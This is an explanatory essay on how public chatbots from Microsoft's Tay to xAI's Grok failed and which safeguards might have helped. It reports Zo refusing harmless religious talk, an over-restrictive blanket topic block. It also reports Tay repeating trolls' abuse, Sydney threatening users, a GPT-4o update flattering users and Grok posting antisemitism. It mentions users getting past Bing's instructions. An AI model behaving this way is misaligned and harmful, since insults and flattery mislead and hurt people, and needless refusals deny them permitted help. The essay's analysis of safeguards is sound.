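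Another student post, Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls*, suggested that Microsoft should block some topics and have Tay learn only from private messages, since trolls might lose interest without an audience. A commenter under the post was less hopeful about the public, writing that "the crowd may be wise but it's also a wise-ass" and citing the British poll in which people voted to name a research ship Boaty McBoatface.

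Private conversation may not be enough to protect a bot, though, since the players who corrupted Anthony Garvan's bot also chatted with it one at a time. Garvan only partly fixed it, according to The Washington Post.

A safer rule would be to let a bot learn from strangers' messages only after someone has checked them. Microsoft could have collected conversations, removed the abuse and retrained Tay later. Its promise that Tay got smarter with every chat would then have been much less exciting, since users would not have seen the improvement for weeks. This rule would also have prevented little of what happened in March 2016 if, as seems likely, Tay learned little from its attackers that day.

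MIT Technology Review objected that none of the obvious fixes addressed the root problem, which was that Tay couldn't tell when people were messing with it. The diagnosis was fair but little use to a company that wanted to release a chatbot in 2016, because getting a bot to recognise mischief was still a research problem. Microsoft could, however, have blocked words and hired moderators straight away.

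### What Zo refused to discuss

IEEE Spectrum reported that Tay's successor, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion. This was a drastic version of Azhar's narrower range of replies. It made the bot harder to provoke, but Zo would refuse someone who wanted to talk about going to church as well as someone trying to start a fight about Islam.

Some people thought Microsoft had put too many limits on Zo, its newer bot. A comment under *TayTweets with Trolls* questioned those limits, and Mind Matters (2018) called Zo worse than Tay in the title of a piece. That claim is hard to accept in terms of harm to other people, because Tay insulted strangers in public and Zo mostly changed the subject, though Zo may well have been more annoying to talk to.

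The refusals didn't always work either. In 2017, when someone asked Zo what it thought about healthcare, it replied that most people practise "it" peacefully but that "the quaran is very violent". The Intercept (2025) recalled the exchange, along with Microsoft's statement that such responses were rare. The question wasn't about religion, so a filter that checked only questions would have let it through. Zo also misspelled "Quran", so a blocklist containing only the usual spelling would have missed the answer.

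Meta launched a new version of its chatbot BlenderBot in 2022 with a disclaimer that the bot could make rude or offensive comments. The Intercept reported that when BlenderBot was asked whether Jewish people control the economy, it answered that it was "not implausible". A disclaimer prepares people who choose to use a bot, but it doesn't help the people the bot insults.

### Human values and wider AI risk

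According to Wikipedia, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy considered Tay's behaviour understandable because it was imitating deliberately offensive users and Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate. On this view, Tay is a small example of how hard it is to give machines human values, since a bot that only imitates people copies their bad behaviour as well as their good behaviour.

Mike Loukides, in O'Reilly's *Learning from Tay*, argued that what people fear in AI is "our own worst selves, externalized and come to life", not an inhuman intelligence. He also cited Google Photos, which had labelled a black couple as "gorillas" the previous June. This example shows that software can produce a racist result without trolls, but it fits his argument less well than Tay does, because Google's program had misclassified a picture rather than repeated an insult someone had fed it.

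Others doubted that Tay showed anything of the kind. In an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, one commenter with a background in machine learning thought Tay had parroted its training text, and concluded that people could learn nothing about AI from the episode, only how the media react to it. Another argued that people can learn little about how a superintelligent system would fail from the failures of narrow systems, which do a limited job.

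One commenter replied that the technology was the least interesting part. They argued that narrow systems are informative because the people who develop, promote and fund them resemble those who will build much more powerful ones. The sceptics hoped developers would put far more effort into the safety of advanced AI than Microsoft had put into a Twitter bot.

The reply is the better argument because it assumes only that companies in a hurry to release something will keep making similar mistakes, not that Tay resembles a superintelligence. One chatbot was weak evidence of that pattern in 2016, but Microsoft provided more in 2023.

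### Sydney on Hacker News

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. It argued with some users and threatened others. Marcus (2023), in an essay that circulated through a Hacker News feed, noted that Tay had lasted 16 hours and Meta's science chatbot Galactica three days, and wondered how long Bing would last. In a later timeline, Marcus wrote that companies had supposedly learned from Tay not to release things too soon and to be careful with products that can learn from the open web.

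In 2018, a Hacker News commenter joked about Tay under a submission by alnis. By 2023, commenters were using Tay in arguments when they discussed an essay in Stratechery, a technology newsletter. The essay's author called a conversation with Sydney the most surprising computer experience of his life.

One Hacker News commenter compared Bing's outbursts to making a calculator spell a rude word upside down, which is funny but doesn't stop people from using it for arithmetic. Another thought this comparison was strained and that Tay was a closer one, because people had found ways to make Tay repeat what they typed. This commenter saw both bots as examples of an old internet problem, in which people constantly find surprising uses for badly defined interfaces. Someone else objected that Tay went much further than Bing because it had denied the Holocaust.

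The commenters also disagreed about how much the failures mattered. One had run dozens of real searches on Bing over a couple of days without meeting any hostility, and concluded that people were deliberately causing the strange cases. But dozens of good searches are weak evidence about a rare fault. If one conversation in a thousand went wrong, someone who had 50 conversations would have about a 95% chance of seeing nothing unusual, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about a thousand bad ones. Another commenter pointed out that users were getting past Bing's instructions by accident as well as on purpose.

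Several people had noticed Bing deleting its own answers after showing them. One commenter guessed that a second AI model was judging whether each finished answer was acceptable, and expected Microsoft to start hiding the text behind an hourglass until the check was complete. This is the output filter of 2016 with a language model instead of a word list. Such a filter could in principle catch "It was made up", because it can read the question and the answer together. But users have to wait longer for each reply, and the second model can also make mistakes.

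Another commenter thought Microsoft had made an avoidable mistake by attaching its own name and Bing's to the chatbot so early. The commenter suggested that a fourth attempt might go better, after Clippy (the unpopular paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office), Tay and Sydney.

Sydney is most relevant to gradual release and testing. After the chatbot unsettled a *New York Times* reporter, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the reporter that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Peter Lee had defended Tay in a similar way. But Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version of Sydney had behaved in much the same way months before, towards a user in India named Gupta. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called that "a futile and desperate attempt". An earlier trial had therefore revealed the problem, even if lab testing couldn't, and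 a gradual release is only useful if the company acts on what the first users find.

Sydney differed from Tay in one important way. It composed its own hostile replies in private conversations, sometimes to people who had not asked for any, so removing a "repeat after me" function would not have helped.

### Flattery and Grok

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users too much. A list of forbidden words would not have caught this, since excessive praise contains none. Adversarial testers looking for abuse might have missed it too. The case supports gradual release, because users may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. It differs from Tay's in that nobody had to attack the model to make it flatter them.

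Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, looks more like Tay. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, said that the technology was different from Tay's but the problem was similar. She argued that technical safeguards alone can't solve hate speech and that companies also need policies.

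Hacker News users also followed Grok's troubles. One thread, *XAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025), concerned a May episode that xAI blamed on an unauthorised modification. The July posts prompted another, *Why Grok Fell in Love with Hitler*, in which vintagedave (2025) linked to a Politico article. That thread earned 31 points, more than the 2018 submission that drew the Tay joke.

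Musk's first explanation was much like Microsoft's in 2016. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". In a fuller account, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI put more of the blame on its own instructions to the bot. It had run experiments to find which lines caused the trouble. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

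An instruction to match the tone of a post can make a bot answer antisemitism with antisemitism, even if it learns nothing from the exchange. The Independent argued that people had tricked earlier chatbots into racism or the bots had picked it up from unfiltered data, whereas Grok appeared to have been following directions. Grok differs from Tay in this respect, since Microsoft had not told Tay to offend anyone. Cleaner data and a ban on learning from strangers would not have removed an instruction that xAI had written, but adversarial testing might have exposed the problem. Before releasing the change, xAI could have shown Grok some antisemitic posts with and without each new instruction.
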